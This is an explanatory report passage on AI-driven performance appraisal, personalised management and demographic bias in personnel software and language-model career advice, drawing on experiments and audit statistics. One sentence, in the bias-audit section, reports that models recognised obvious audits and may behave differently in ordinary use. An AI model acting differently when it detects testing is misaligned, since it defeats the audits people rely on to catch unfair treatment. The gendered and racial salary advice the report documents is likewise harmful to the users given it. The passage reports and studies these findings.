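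The result was very different when there was something objective to rate. In an earlier experiment, workers had typed out text from hard-to-read images, on ten pages of ten images each. Human raters saw a worker's result on one page, along with the average for all workers, and estimated the worker's percentage of correct answers across all ten pages. Rilke and Sliwka gave GPT-5-mini the same information. The model's estimates allowed for luck on the page observed, as good estimates should. For a worker with three correct answers out of ten, it gave about 36%, between the 30% on that page and the overall average of 42.5%. Human raters made a similar allowance on average, but individuals varied widely, and they gave almost ten points more when they knew the rating would determine the worker's bonus. The model's ratings did not change with the bonus. They were closer to workers' actual results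 than the human ratings were, by about 9 points without a bonus and 13 points with one.

Marta's job includes both kinds of work. Her weekly file count is like the typing task, and a model could probably correct for an unusually good or bad week better than her manager could. There is no agreed score for how well she calms a distressed customer, so a model's rating of that is more likely to be politely average, like a manager's.

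Scores can also depend on how the model is asked to rate people. In the typing experiment, GPT-5-mini put 56.5% of workers in the middle category when the scale used labels such as "Meets Expectations". Given the same evidence about each worker, it no longer clustered them this way when the labels referred to fifths of the workforce. Rating people in groups raised the average score of the chief executives but lowered the average for job applications in another of Rilke and Sliwka's experiments. Speer, Perrotta and Kordsmeyer found that replacing GPT-4's five-point scale with a three-point one reduced its agreement with managers' ratings by 16%. A supplier could therefore change an employee's score by rewording an instruction that neither the employee nor the manager sees.

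Evidence is mixed on whether language models respond consistently to identical requests. *The Stability Trap* (2026) tests language models as judges of AI-written performance reviews and career statements. For the career statements, the judges gave the same verdict every time on six of seven questions, including whether the tone was motivating. Their verdicts on the reviews were similarly stable, but consistent verdicts on tone do not show that a review is accurate.

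Language models also review scientific papers, and research on their reviews suggests that harder judgements are less stable. In *Review Arcade* (2026), average results hardly changed between runs, but four models with freely available weights gave at least one different score in three runs for 40.5% of papers. An employer that checked only the averages would miss this instability, which matters most to the individual employee. Averaging several runs would help, but it would not remove the effect of wording, which was much larger in the same study.

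A model whose scores agree with people's may still be judging the wrong thing. *Style over Substance?* (2026) finds that Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for 504 conference papers were closer to the average human score than a typical human reviewer's were, but warns that this does not rule out a bias towards certain ways of writing. A similar bias in appraisals could penalise employees who write in a second language. Assessments are also limited by the records available to the model. *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) gives the example of a manager who asks a model to score a colleague's communication from 1 to 10 using emails and chats, and points out that much valuable work leaves no digital trace. For example, a model that reads an employee's messages will not see that she settled a dispute between two colleagues over coffee.

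Researchers have done less direct testing of the accuracy of AI-written reviews than of scores. When JPMorgan Chase allowed managers to use AI to help write reviews, executives and management experts told Carrier Management (2025) that this could save time and even produce more useful feedback, but warned against outsourcing too much. These are opinions, and checking them would require comparing drafts with what employees did. A draft that starts from a manager's rating, as in SAP's tool, adds no independent evidence for that rating, however well it reads. If another model later scores the text, the score will partly reflect the first model's prose.

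### Statistical rules and expert judgement

These error rates need to be compared with those of human judgement, because without software Marta's manager would still have to judge her. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) provides the best-known comparison for work. It pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. In these studies, a formula and human experts used essentially the same information to predict how people would do at work or in education. The formulas ranged from simple sums of test scores to ones with weights estimated from data.

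| Outcome at work | Correlation with formula's prediction | Correlation with experts' prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and in many cases had more information than the formula used. Kuncel and colleagues attribute their weaker results to inconsistency and too much attention to striking details. An expert may give great weight to an interview for one person and to past achievements for another, without gaining enough insight to make up for the inconsistency. Earlier research found that a formula using an expert's own average weights predicts better than that expert. Under the strictest correction for fitting weights to chance patterns, the formulas' advantage shrank, and it disappeared for two of the five work and academic outcomes, but it never reversed.

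This is a serious argument against replacing an imperfect model with a manager's intuition, but it supports some kinds of software more than others. The formulas mostly combined tests, interviews and exercises designed to measure ability, whereas products for managing employees often rely on job titles, emails and course records created for other purposes. The search for studies ended in 2008, before language models. A language model whose rating changes with the wording of the prompt lacks some of the consistency that gave the formulas their advantage. Where the outcome was a supervisor's rating, the formula was predicting a measure that depends heavily on the rater.

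The advantage is also smaller for one person than the averages suggest. If predictions and outcomes follow a bell curve, the formula's correlation of 0.44 means that, of two randomly chosen employees, the one with the better prediction will perform better about 65% of the time. With the experts' correlation of 0.28, this happens 59% of the time. For advancement, the figures are 64% for the formula and 62% for the experts. An insurer filling hundreds of posts would gain from using the formula, but if it ranks Marta below a colleague, there is still a good chance that the order is wrong.

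Advancement also reflects whom a firm promoted, which may differ from who would have succeeded if given the chance. A formula that predicts promotion well could still be a poor basis for advising Marta on her career, because it does not estimate what the supervision course would do for her or include which job she wants. Whether better average accuracy is enough to justify a decision about her is a separate question of legitimacy.

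Managers may want to overrule a score because they know something the formula leaves out. Kuncel and colleagues report that such insights typically add little or nothing to predictions, so frequent overruling is likely to make the predictions worse. But they note that people are good at gathering information and less good at combining it. Marta and her manager could therefore improve the assessment by correcting its inputs, for example by removing a programming skill she does not have or adding the three months she spent running the team while its leader was ill. A fixed rule could then weigh the corrected record the same way as everyone else's.

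## Does tailoring management to each person work better than treating people alike?

Tailoring can work better than a common policy only if different actions suit different people and the employer can tell in advance which action suits whom. An accurate forecast, such as Marta's 35% chance of resigning, doesn't establish either condition.

### Predicting an outcome and changing it

Suppose managers can hold a retention talk, a private conversation about what would persuade someone to stay. Let Y be 1 if an employee resigns within a year and 0 if she stays. Y(1) is the outcome if her manager holds the talk, and Y(0) is the outcome if the manager does not. X stands for what the firm knows about her, such as her job, tenure and flight risk. The treatment effect for people with given characteristics is

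E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]

E means the average, and the vertical bar means "among people with". The formula gives the average difference the talk makes among employees with the same X. A flight-risk model instead estimates E[Y | X], the share of such employees who resign under the firm's usual practice.

Nobody can observe the effect of a talk on Marta herself, because she either has one or does not. The insurer can estimate the average effect by choosing at random who gets a talk and comparing the two groups. Its past records are a poor substitute because managers tend to talk to the people they are already worried about, so employees who had a talk may have resigned more often than the rest even if the talks helped.

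The invented figures below show how risk and treatment effect can come apart.

| Group | Resign without a talk | Resign after a talk | Departures prevented by 100 talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 40% | 38% | 2 |
| Low risk | 15% | 8% | 7 |

Offering retention talks to the employees most likely to leave can be a mistake even if every flight-risk score is accurate. Many of them may already have accepted another offer, while people in the low-risk group may have a complaint that a manager can fix. Suppose a talk costs $1,000 in managers' time and replacing a leaver costs $30,000. If 100 talks prevent two departures in the high-risk group and seven in the low-risk group, the firm loses $40,000 on the first group and gains $110,000 on the second.

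At another firm the high-risk group might respond better, and only a comparison of this kind would show whether it does. The problem also arises with real data. Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, cite two earlier studies that warn against simply targeting the people at highest risk, because doing so has shown little benefit. *Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women* (2022) examines programmes that help women move into technology jobs. With places for 15% of applicants, choosing the women predicted to benefit most produced results 86% better than choosing at random. It also did better than choosing by the women's starting position or predicted final outcome.

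Shchetkina and Berman also mention research on school dropout, where individual risk scores added no opportunities for targeting beyond those in data about pupils' surroundings. The same could be true of scores for employees. If Marta's score is high mainly because her department has a bad manager, the insurer would do better to deal with the manager than to offer separate talks to everyone in the department.

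### When one policy is best for everyone

Even when groups of employees respond very differently to a management practice, there may be no reason to tailor it. Suppose coaching by a manager helps new staff close four more files a week and experienced staff three more, while coaching by software helps new staff close one more and experienced staff two more. The manager's coaching is better for both groups, so the firm should give it to everyone.

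Now suppose the manager's coaching adds only one file for experienced staff, so the software helps them more than coaching does. If the two groups are equal in size, tailoring adds an average of three files per person, compared with 2.5 for the best uniform policy. Shchetkina and Berman use the term "crossover" for cases where the best action differs between groups. Tailoring beats the best uniform policy only in those cases.

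Shchetkina and Berman tested the benefit of personalisation using two large American experiments with messages encouraging people to get a flu vaccination. The first experiment had 22 messages and the second had 19. Compared with sending everyone the single best message, choosing a message for each person improved results by 4% in the first experiment and 18% in the second. Responses to the same message varied much more in the second, largely because the researchers had more relevant data on the people involved. Shchetkina and Berman also list business studies with disappointing results. In one, giving every customer the shortest free trial worked better than setting its length by algorithm. In another, the effect of targeting ranged from −31% to +15%, depending on the data.

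These studies concern patients and customers, but the same comparison works for employees. A supplier that compares its personalised coaching with no coaching tests only whether coaching helps. To test whether personalising it helps, the supplier would have to compare those employees with a group given the best standard course.

### How much data tailoring needs

Detecting that an action works better for one group than for another takes far more people than detecting that it works on average. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, derives the figure of 16 in two steps. Suppose a firm tests a training course on N employees, half of them new and half experienced, and randomly picks half of each group to attend. Their results have a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of σ.

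The average effect is the difference between two averages, each based on N/2 people. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N. To find out whether the course helps new staff more, the firm has to calculate an effect for each group and subtract one from the other. This calculation uses four averages, each based on only N/4 people, so its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large.

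Suppose the course raises new employees' scores by 25 points and experienced employees' scores by 15. The average effect is 20 points, and the difference between the groups is 10, half as large. The firm's estimate of that difference is also half as precise as its estimate of the average effect, so the difference is only a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, the firm needs 4² = 16 times as many people to detect the difference as reliably as the average effect.

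For example, suppose a course improves performance by 0.2 standard deviations, a modest but useful amount. By these formulas, a trial needs 784 employees for the usual 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting a difference of 0.1 in the effect between new and experienced staff takes 12,544 employees. A firm with 250 employees could not reliably measure the average effect, one with 5,000 could measure the average but not the difference, and HP, with its 330,000, could measure both.

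The multiple depends on how much the effect differs between groups. Gelman notes that it falls to four if the difference is as large as the average effect, and to one if the difference is twice as large. In the retention example, the difference of five percentage points is slightly larger than the average effect of 4.5, but the firm would still need about 8,500 employees in its trial to detect it, compared with about 2,600 to detect the average effect. Both examples use only two groups, whereas personalised systems usually divide people by many characteristics at once, leaving fewer people in each combination.

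An employer that looks for differences in how groups of employees respond, using a trial too small to detect them reliably, risks finding misleading ones. Gelman calculates that a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting a difference between groups half that size. When it does detect one, the estimate is on average more than three times too large. An analyst who compares the results by age, department, tenure and personality may well find a striking difference and build a policy on it.

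Suppliers could overcome the shortage of data by pooling records from many customers, but only if those records show what each employee was offered and why, and if a talk or a course has much the same effect at an insurer as at a supermarket chain.

### The search for methods that suit each learner

Education researchers were looking for this kind of crossover long before personnel software existed. In 1957 the psychologist Lee Cronbach urged the field to study how people's aptitudes interact with the treatments they receive. Cronbach and Richard Snow's *Aptitudes and Instructional Methods* (1977) reviewed the resulting research on teaching and found that many of the interactions were inconsistent across studies.

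The best-known version of the idea is learning styles, the belief that some people learn best from pictures, others from words and others by doing. Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues argue in *Learning Styles* (2008) that to test this belief, researchers would have to sort learners by style, assign them at random to different teaching methods and give everyone the same test. The results would support the belief if visual learners did better with pictures and verbal learners did better with words. Pashler and colleagues found very few studies with this design, and several of those contradicted the theory. People do have preferences about how to study, but following those preferences did not reliably help them learn.

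A later meta-analysis, *Is it really a neuromyth?* (Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger, 2024), found a small average benefit from matching teaching to learning style. But only about a quarter of the outcomes showed the crossover the theory requires, and Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger judged the benefit too small and too infrequent to justify widespread use.

Prior knowledge is a better basis for tailoring than learning style. Beginners tend to learn more from worked examples and close guidance, but these can slow down people who already know the subject. This research gives some support to a training system that lets Marta skip the modules she has mastered, but very little to one that sends her videos because she scored as a visual learner on a questionnaire.

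### Trials of coaching, feedback and incentives

The most direct workplace test of tailoring concerns pay incentives. In *The Algorithmic Assignment of Incentive Schemes*, Opitz, Sliwka and colleagues (2023) ran two large experiments with workers under different schemes. They used workers' demographics, personality traits and preferences to predict how each would respond, and an algorithm then assigned each worker a scheme. Performance was significantly higher than when everyone was given the single best scheme. But the algorithm relied on accurate answers about personality and preferences, and employees who knew that their answers would determine their pay scheme would have a reason to answer strategically.

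Trials of AI coaching have mostly tested whether software coaches better than people do. Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, studied 265 new employees at an Asian financial company who phoned borrowers to collect overdue loans. Each made 100 calls a day for a month. Every day, either an AI system or an experienced manager reviewed five of the employee's calls and emailed the employee, pointing out mistakes and suggesting better wording. The company also randomly chose whether to tell each employee that the feedback came from the AI or from a manager, so about half were told the wrong source.

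| Who gave the feedback | Who employees thought gave it | Average collected per day (local currency) | Mistakes corrected by the fourth week |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 11,212 | 14.1 |
| AI | Manager | 11,882 | 18.4 |
| Manager | AI | 9,994 | 5.3 |
| Manager | Manager | 10,489 | 6.3 |

Overall, employees who received AI feedback collected 12.9% more than those who received feedback from managers. The AI identified more than twice as many mistakes per email as managers did and made more suggestions for correcting each one. But employees who believed their feedback came from AI collected 5.4% less than those who believed it came from a manager. In a survey, they reported trusting the feedback less and worrying more that AI would replace them. Among employees who were told the true source of their feedback, those with AI feedback collected about 7% more than those with feedback from a manager.

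This is good evidence that software can improve performance in a structured task, but it is little evidence about tailoring. The managers' feedback was also personalised, because it dealt with each employee's own calls, and no group received standard advice. Tong and colleagues also found that knowing about the AI did less harm to employees with longer tenure, and they suggest that firms use AI feedback for veterans and human feedback for novices. Nobody in the trial had worked at the company for more than seven months, so it did not test how veterans would react.

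*Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to testing who benefits from which kind of coach. In the first randomised experiment, middle-ranked sales agents gained most from having an AI coach rather than a human manager, while the lowest- and highest-ranked gained little. Luo and colleagues attribute this to information overload among the lowest-ranked agents and dislike of AI among the highest-ranked. In a second experiment, the lowest-ranked agents' performance improved when the AI gave them less feedback. In a third, AI and human coaches together did better than either alone.

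These results support adjusting the amount of feedback to what a person can absorb. They are weaker evidence for assigning some agents to software and others to managers, because agents who gain only a little from the AI still benefit from it. If combining software and managers works best for everyone, a firm that can afford both has no reason to give anyone only one.

These AI systems predate today's language models. More recent trials tend to study assistants that help with a task, rather than software that decides what each employee should learn. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment with customer-service staff at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, in which access to a language-model assistant improved average service. The weakest fifth of agents chose to use it in 39.3% of cases and the strongest fifth in 18.3%, without an algorithm deciding who needed help.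 An employer considering personalised coaching could compare it with the simpler policy of offering everyone help and letting each person decide how much to use.

Whether AI tools help weaker or stronger workers more also depends on the task. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), finds that inexperienced and weaker workers usually gain most on simple tasks, but that results for complex tasks are mixed. More than 70% of the reviewed experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. A rule that assigned AI coaching by skill level might therefore work for Marta's routine claims but fail for her negotiations with distressed customers.

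### Moving people to jobs that suit them

The strongest evidence that matching matters comes from human managers. *Making the Invisible Hand Visible* (Minni, 2025) analysed ten years of records from a consumer goods multinational, covering more than 200,000 office workers and 30,000 managers. Minni identified "high-flyers", the 26% of managers who were promoted to management unusually young. The firm regularly rotates managers between teams for reasons unrelated to the workers in them, so Minni could compare teams that went from an ordinary manager to a high-flyer with teams that went from one ordinary manager to another.

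Seven years after gaining a high-flyer manager, workers had made 40% more sideways moves within the firm and earned 13% more. In the 2024 version of Minni's paper, the estimated pay gain was 30%, based on steps up the salary scale, so it is clearer that pay rose than by how much. Among field sales staff in 15 countries, sales performance was also 0.347 standard deviations higher after three years, enough to move an average seller ahead of about 64% of colleagues.

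Minni estimates that sideways moves explain 64% of the pay gain. Workers kept the benefit after a high-flyer left, which suggests that they had found better jobs and were not merely responding to closer supervision. Workers whose pay had previously grown slowly gained about as much as the others. This supports Huang et al.'s argument that people do better when their work fits them, and suggests that a firm would be wrong to reserve career guidance for its top performers.

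Software might not be able to do the same. High-flying managers spent 19% more time in one-to-one meetings, and workers described good managers as mentors who gave structured feedback and created opportunities suited to their skills and ambitions. Workers with high-flying managers were also more inclined to try new roles through the firm's online platform for internal moves and short projects. Such a platform may therefore work best when a manager encourages people to explore it. An algorithm trained on past moves would also have trouble proposing the less obvious transfers that these managers brought about, such as from logistics to customer service.

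A better match for the firm may be a worse one for the employee. Cowgill, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Matching on the Job?*, studied an internal talent marketplace at a large American software company, where 318 workers and 517 managers ranked each other. The firm then matched them using deferred acceptance. In this procedure, workers apply to their first choices, managers provisionally hold the applicant they prefer, and rejected workers try their next choice until there are no more applications to make.

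The company had also built a model that scored how valuable each possible match would be to the business, based on skills, experience and past results. Cowgill and colleagues used it to calculate the assignment the firm would have preferred. This averaged 0.80 on the firm's scale, 33% better than random assignment, which averaged 0.60. The assignment based on preferences averaged 0.63, only 5% better than random. But it gave workers, on average, a job in the top 3% of their rankings, while the firm's preferred assignment gave them one 44% of the way down, about as good as a random job.

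Much of the conflict was about learning. Workers favoured jobs where they could learn new skills, most of which would also be useful to other employers, whereas the firm's score was higher for jobs where they could use skills they already had. Using such a score, the insurer would keep giving Marta complex claims, which she handles well, while she might prefer a job that taught her to supervise.

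The 33% is a gain in score, not in measured output. Nobody worked in the assignments that the firm would have preferred, and an assignment chosen to maximise a score will do well on that score. Cowgill and colleagues found that people in higher-scoring matches performed more of the required skills well, so the score has some value. Even if the score is right, the firm has to consider who would leave. Suppose 95% of workers stay when the firm follows their preferences. Using the average scores, the firm's own assignment produces more only if at least 75% stay, before counting the cost of replacing those who leave.

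### Which claims have support

Higher productivity is the best supported of the benefits that Huang et al. predict. Opitz and colleagues showed that tailored incentives can work better than the best single scheme for everyone, and the experiments with sales agents suggest that adjusting the amount of feedback helps those who struggle. Neither result shows that it would work to have software choose each person's supervision, courses and career path together.

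The prediction that personalisation will make employees think better of the firm's personnel practices is probably too general. People may welcome a choice of projects but resent being assigned one by an algorithm for the firm's benefit, though both count as personalised. In Tong and colleagues' trial, employees trusted feedback less when they thought it came from AI, even when a manager had written it.

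None of these trials tested the predicted gains in flexibility, return on personnel spending or company profits. Return on spending is particularly easy to overstate, because a fair calculation includes the cost of collecting the data and the money the firm would save by buying one good course for everyone. Career guidance also takes a long time to evaluate. In the 2024 version of Minni's paper, extra transfers kept rising for five years after a high-flyer arrived, so a firm that tried career software for six months could miss most of its effects, good or bad.

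## Which groups of employees do personalised systems disadvantage?

Some employees can lose out even when there is an average gain like the one Minni measured. The strongest evidence concerns women whose managers underrate their potential. This evidence comes from human ratings, but software may learn from such ratings. Tests of language models show that their career and pay advice can also vary with a person's race, age or way of writing, although models differ in which groups they favour. A system can also disadvantage disabled employees by treating them the same as everyone else.

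### How group differences enter the data

If managers underrate a group of employees, a model trained to predict their ratings will underrate that group too. In the same way, it would reproduce the low ratings given by an unusually strict head of one office.

Gaps in the records can have the same effect. Microsoft's skills service uses only the past 90 days of activity, so it has no recent work to draw on for an employee returning from six months' parental leave. Training colleagues in person may leave no written record. If the records didn't show that Marta had supervised people, the system would not show her the team-leader job.

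Even complete employee records reflect the opportunities people have had. Bircan, Friebel and Stahl (2025), in *Gender Promotion Gaps in Knowledge Work*, analysed more than 10,000 investment projects at a financial institution where women early in their careers received fewer promotions than men. The choice of project team leaders was crucial in explaining the gap. Software that bases career advice on the number of projects an employee has led would carry the effect of those past assignments into its advice, even if it counted the projects accurately.

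A system can also treat groups differently without recording who belongs to them, if other data act as a proxy. Part-time work can stand in for sex, graduation year for age, home address for race and absences for disability. Suppose 60% of women and 10% of men at the insurer have worked part time, and a model deducts 10 points for it. Women lose six points on average and men lose one, although the model has no field for sex. It is just as hard to remove such clues from written records. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research on nine language models in which the prose of résumés revealed people's demographic identity even without identifying details.

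Models that predict an employee's next job can repeat past job segregation. If women in a claims department have mostly become technical specialists and men have mostly become team leaders, a model with access to sex or a proxy for it will suggest those paths. It will also do well in testing, because the test data contain the same pattern.

Software that assesses employees' speech or writing can be less accurate for people with some accents or dialects. Suppose a call-monitoring system checks whether employees say ten required phrases. Its transcription misses 5% of the phrases for most staff, but 20% for staff with an accent it handles badly. Employees who say all ten phrases would then score 9.5 on average in the first group and 8 in the second. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) reviews studies in which language models did worse on several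 tasks in African American Vernacular English than in Standardized American English.

### Potential ratings and promotion at a retail chain

Benson, Li and Shue (2022), in *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*, studied 29,809 management-track employees at a large North American retail chain between 2011 and 2015. Each year supervisors rated each employee's past performance and potential as low, medium or high on a "Nine Box" grid. Supervisors had little formal guidance on what potential meant. The firm used the ratings to find candidates for vacancies, but employees did not see them.

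Women made up 56% of entry-level store workers, 48% of department managers, 35% of store managers and 14% of district managers. Among employees with Nine Box ratings, 11.0% of women and 12.6% of men were promoted each year, a 13% lower rate for women. Performance ratings did not explain this gap.

| Rating | Women's chance of receiving it, relative to men's |
|---|---|
| High performance | 7.4% higher |
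| Low potential | 12% higher |
| Medium potential | 15% lower |
| High potential | 28% lower |

Potential ratings counted for more than performance ratings in promotions. Moving from medium to high potential was associated with a rise of 9.0 percentage points in the annual promotion rate, compared with 3.2 points for the same move in performance. When Benson and colleagues compared women and men with the same potential rating, the promotion gap shrank by 53%, or by 33% when they also held performance, age, tenure, race and location constant.

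The effect is clearest among the best performers. *Supplemental Appendix for "Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2025) gives the share of men and women with each combination of performance and potential ratings. From these figures, about half of the men with high performance ratings had low potential ratings, compared with about 59% of the women. Among high performers with low potential ratings, 8% of men and 6% of women were promoted each year. Among those with medium potential ratings, the rate was 25% for both.

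Women's later performance and retention did not justify their lower potential ratings. A year later, women's performance ratings were slightly higher than those of men who had started with the same two ratings, by about 0.03 points on the three-point scale, and women were less likely to leave. The difference in performance is small, but there would have been none if the potential ratings had been accurate. Managers nevertheless gave the same women lower potential ratings again the following year.

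Benson and colleagues considered other explanations for the gap. Mothers might turn down promotions, but the gap persisted among employees over 50, who are less likely to have young children. For promotions within the same state, potential ratings explained nearly 80% of the gap. Managers might expect women to take more leave, but women took only 0.05 months more a year than men, and the study estimated that about four extra months would be needed to justify the gap in ratings. Managers might also have overrated women's performance. The researchers tested this in the appendix using 1,062 workers with both Nine Box ratings and sales records. The women sold more relative to their targets and received higher performance ratings, but had lower potential ratings.

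The gap between men's and women's potential ratings seems to arise partly because managers used the ratings to keep people who might quit. After a colleague on the same team was promoted, the men who were not promoted left at a rate 32% above the firm's average, and the women at a rate 12% above it. Managers gave higher potential ratings to people they thought likely to leave, although those people did not perform better later. This explains only 12% to 14% of the gap. Stereotypes may explain some of the rest, since the gap was wider in counties where fewer managers were women, but that is only a correlation.

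The study's claim that the firm promoted too few women is less secure. To test it, Benson and colleagues looked at people who won promotion only because their job title happened to have many openings. Among them, women did better afterwards than men. But in the 2025 appendix the difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so chance could explain it.

### What a model would learn from these ratings

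If the retailer used these data to train software to predict managers' ratings of employees' potential, the software would learn to give lower scores to records that resemble women's. Testing it against the same managers' ratings would not reveal this. Training it on promotions instead would change little, because the ratings influenced who was promoted.

The model could also learn to associate a risk of resignation with high potential. An employer whose software rates both employees' potential and the risk of losing them, as Oracle's app does, should check whether one rating affects the other.

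A model trained to predict later performance could do better, because its training data might show that women tend to exceed their potential ratings. It would still depend on managers' opinions of performance, and it would have data on performance in more senior jobs only for people the firm had promoted.

### When users prefer the biased advice

People may not follow advice even after it has been corrected for bias. *When Biased Humans Meet Debiased AI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested two versions of a program that recommends college majors. The team first published the experiment in 2022 as *Do Humans Prefer Debiased AI Algorithms?* They trained the program on the "likes" and declared majors of 16,619 Facebook users. The "gender-aware" version advised women based on other women's choices and men based on other men's. The debiased version used everyone's choices and removed a measure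 of gender from each person's profile.

To do this, it represented each person as a list of numbers, u, and calculated the direction, v, that separates the average woman's list from the average man's. It then computed

u′ = u − (u · v)v

where u · v measures how far the profile points in that direction. If u is (0.6, 0.8) and v is (1, 0), the new profile is (0, 0.8). In tests on the Facebook data, the debiased version was fairer and at least as accurate.

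The 202 participants were students at a university in Maryland, not employees. Each rated three recommendations, giving 1 to a subject they would consider as a future career, 0 to one they would not and 0.5 if they were unsure. Recommendations from the gender-aware version averaged 0.372, and those from the debiased version averaged 0.279. The gender-aware version recommended computer science and mechanical engineering only to men, while the debiased version recommended computer science to men and women at similar rates.

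The aversion to unstereotyped advice came mostly from men. Their average score was 0.467 for majors they saw as male-dominated and 0.145 for those they saw as female-dominated, whereas women's scores hardly differed. But the debiased version also dropped an adjustment that favoured popular majors, so some students may have rejected a major because it was obscure rather than because it defied a stereotype. The experiment cannot separate the two reasons.

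An employer that tunes its career software to maximise clicks could end up choosing the more biased version. How often employees accept suggestions is also a poor measure of good guidance, since one suggestion an employee had never considered may be more useful to her than three she would have thought of herself.

This experiment predates the widespread use of chatbots for career advice. More recently, *Where Should I Study?* (2025) found that versions of Llama and Gemma also steered people by gender, with men directed towards engineering, and women and transgender people towards social policy. Women and transgender people still received many social-policy suggestions when the request emphasised a strong engineering background. The paper did not test whether users preferred these gendered suggestions.

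### Career and pay advice from language models

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) studied negotiation advice in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, the largest recent test of career advice. They sent 86,000 requests to four language models on behalf of invented job candidates who differed only in gender, age and occupation. In 80,000 requests, only first names and pronouns indicated gender. All four models recommended higher salary targets for men, with gaps ranging from $1,594 (Llama 3.3 70B) to $15,915 (Claude Sonnet 4.6).

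The models also ranked 25 employment terms by priority, putting remote work, parental leave and flexible hours higher for women, and shares, relocation assistance and severance pay higher for men. In a separate set of open-ended requests, 80% of mentions of childcare support were in advice to women and 89% of mentions of client engagement were in advice to men. None of the requests mentioned children or preferences.

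The candidates were applying for jobs, but an AI coach could give the same kind of advice to an employee preparing for a pay review. If Marta followed it, she might ask for Fridays at home while a male colleague asked for bigger clients, and only his request would build experience towards promotion. Born and colleagues did not test how people respond to the advice, so its effect on careers is unknown. They also used only names that Americans associate with White people.

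Kearney and colleagues added the same request for a starting salary recommendation to 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots, then compared the answers that Llama 3 and Qwen3 gave to different groups. Both models recommended less to most non-White users than to White users, and older people also received lower figures. The differences by ethnicity and gender were small, at most just over $400.

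Llama 3 recommended higher salaries for women than for men in that study, the opposite of what Born and colleagues found with a later Llama model. The two studies used different models, questions and cues, with one relying on names and pronouns and the other on people's conversations. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group changed models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped. A system could therefore pass a test based on names and still treat people differently because of how they write.

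The form of the question also affects which candidates a model favours. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they allowed for the number of tests. The models also recognised obvious audits nearly every time, so an audit that finds no bias may not show how a model behaves in ordinary use.

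These results don't cancel the salary gaps, which appeared in all four models. The findings may differ because Born and colleagues asked for advice while giving little information about the person, which left more room for stereotypes than a choice between two identical applications. Software that advises employees will often have more information, but a manager who types two lines into a chatbot gives it very little.

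Appraisal has had less direct testing, and the closest comparison is the review of academic papers. *Prestige over merit* (2025) reports an experiment on more than 1,000 economics papers in which language models rated the same work higher when it was attributed to top male authors and elite institutions. The experiment combines sex with fame, so it doesn't show how much each matters. An appraisal tool with access to an employee's name, job title and university has similar cues.

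### Auditing a management-track recommendation

Suppose the insurer's software suggests a management track to 30 of 200 men (15%) and 18 of 200 women (9%). The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.60. Under the US four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible discrimination. To reach 0.80, the software would have to suggest the track to 24 women.

A significance test asks how easily chance could produce such a gap. Across both groups, the software suggested the track to 48 of 400 people, or 12%, so

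z = (0.15 − 0.09) / √(0.12 × 0.88 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 1.85

The recommendations fail the four-fifths rule, but the gap narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level, for which the z-score threshold is 1.96. If the system had no tendency to favour either sex, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 6.5% of audits.

The ratio measures the size of the gap but does not account for chance. If the true rate were 12% for both sexes, women's rate would still fall below four-fifths of men's in about one audit in five. The significance test can miss a real gap when the sample is small. If the true rates were 15% and 9%, an audit of 400 people would fail to reach significance at the 5% level more than half the time, so a non-significant result does not show that a system is fair. In a large firm, a gap can pass the four-fifths test and still be statistically significant.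 If the rates were 1,000 of 2,000 men and 900 of 2,000 women, the ratio would be 0.90 but z would be about 3.2.

The insurer should therefore treat its result as a reason to investigate. It could combine several rounds of recommendations, as long as it allows for the same people appearing more than once, and it could look at where the gap arises. The departments might look like this:

| Department | Men suggested | Women suggested |
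|---|---|---|
| Claims | 3 of 50 (6%) | 9 of 150 (6%) |
| Sales | 27 of 150 (18%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| Whole firm | 30 of 200 (15%) | 18 of 200 (9%) |

Within each department, the software treats men and women alike. The whole gap arises because it favours sales staff, most of whom are men. Changing the names on the records would reveal nothing, because the software does not use them. The insurer has to ask whether sales staff make better managers, and why so few women work in sales. Benson and colleagues chose not to adjust their main results for job role for a similar reason. If sex affects which jobs people get, comparing only people in the same job hides part of the gap.

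An audit also has to compare the right groups. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) applied the four-fifths rule to models that score job applicants. GPT-4o treated men and women almost equally, but its ratio for race was 0.77, below the rule's threshold of 0.80. Every general-purpose language model in the comparison fell below that threshold for at least one combination of race and sex. At the insurer, however, a check on older women from one ethnic minority might cover only six people, too few for either test to be useful.

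Neither test shows whether the software picks the people who would do well. To find out, the insurer would need to know how many of the women it passed over would have made good managers, and it cannot learn this without making some of them managers.

### Equal treatment and tailored treatment

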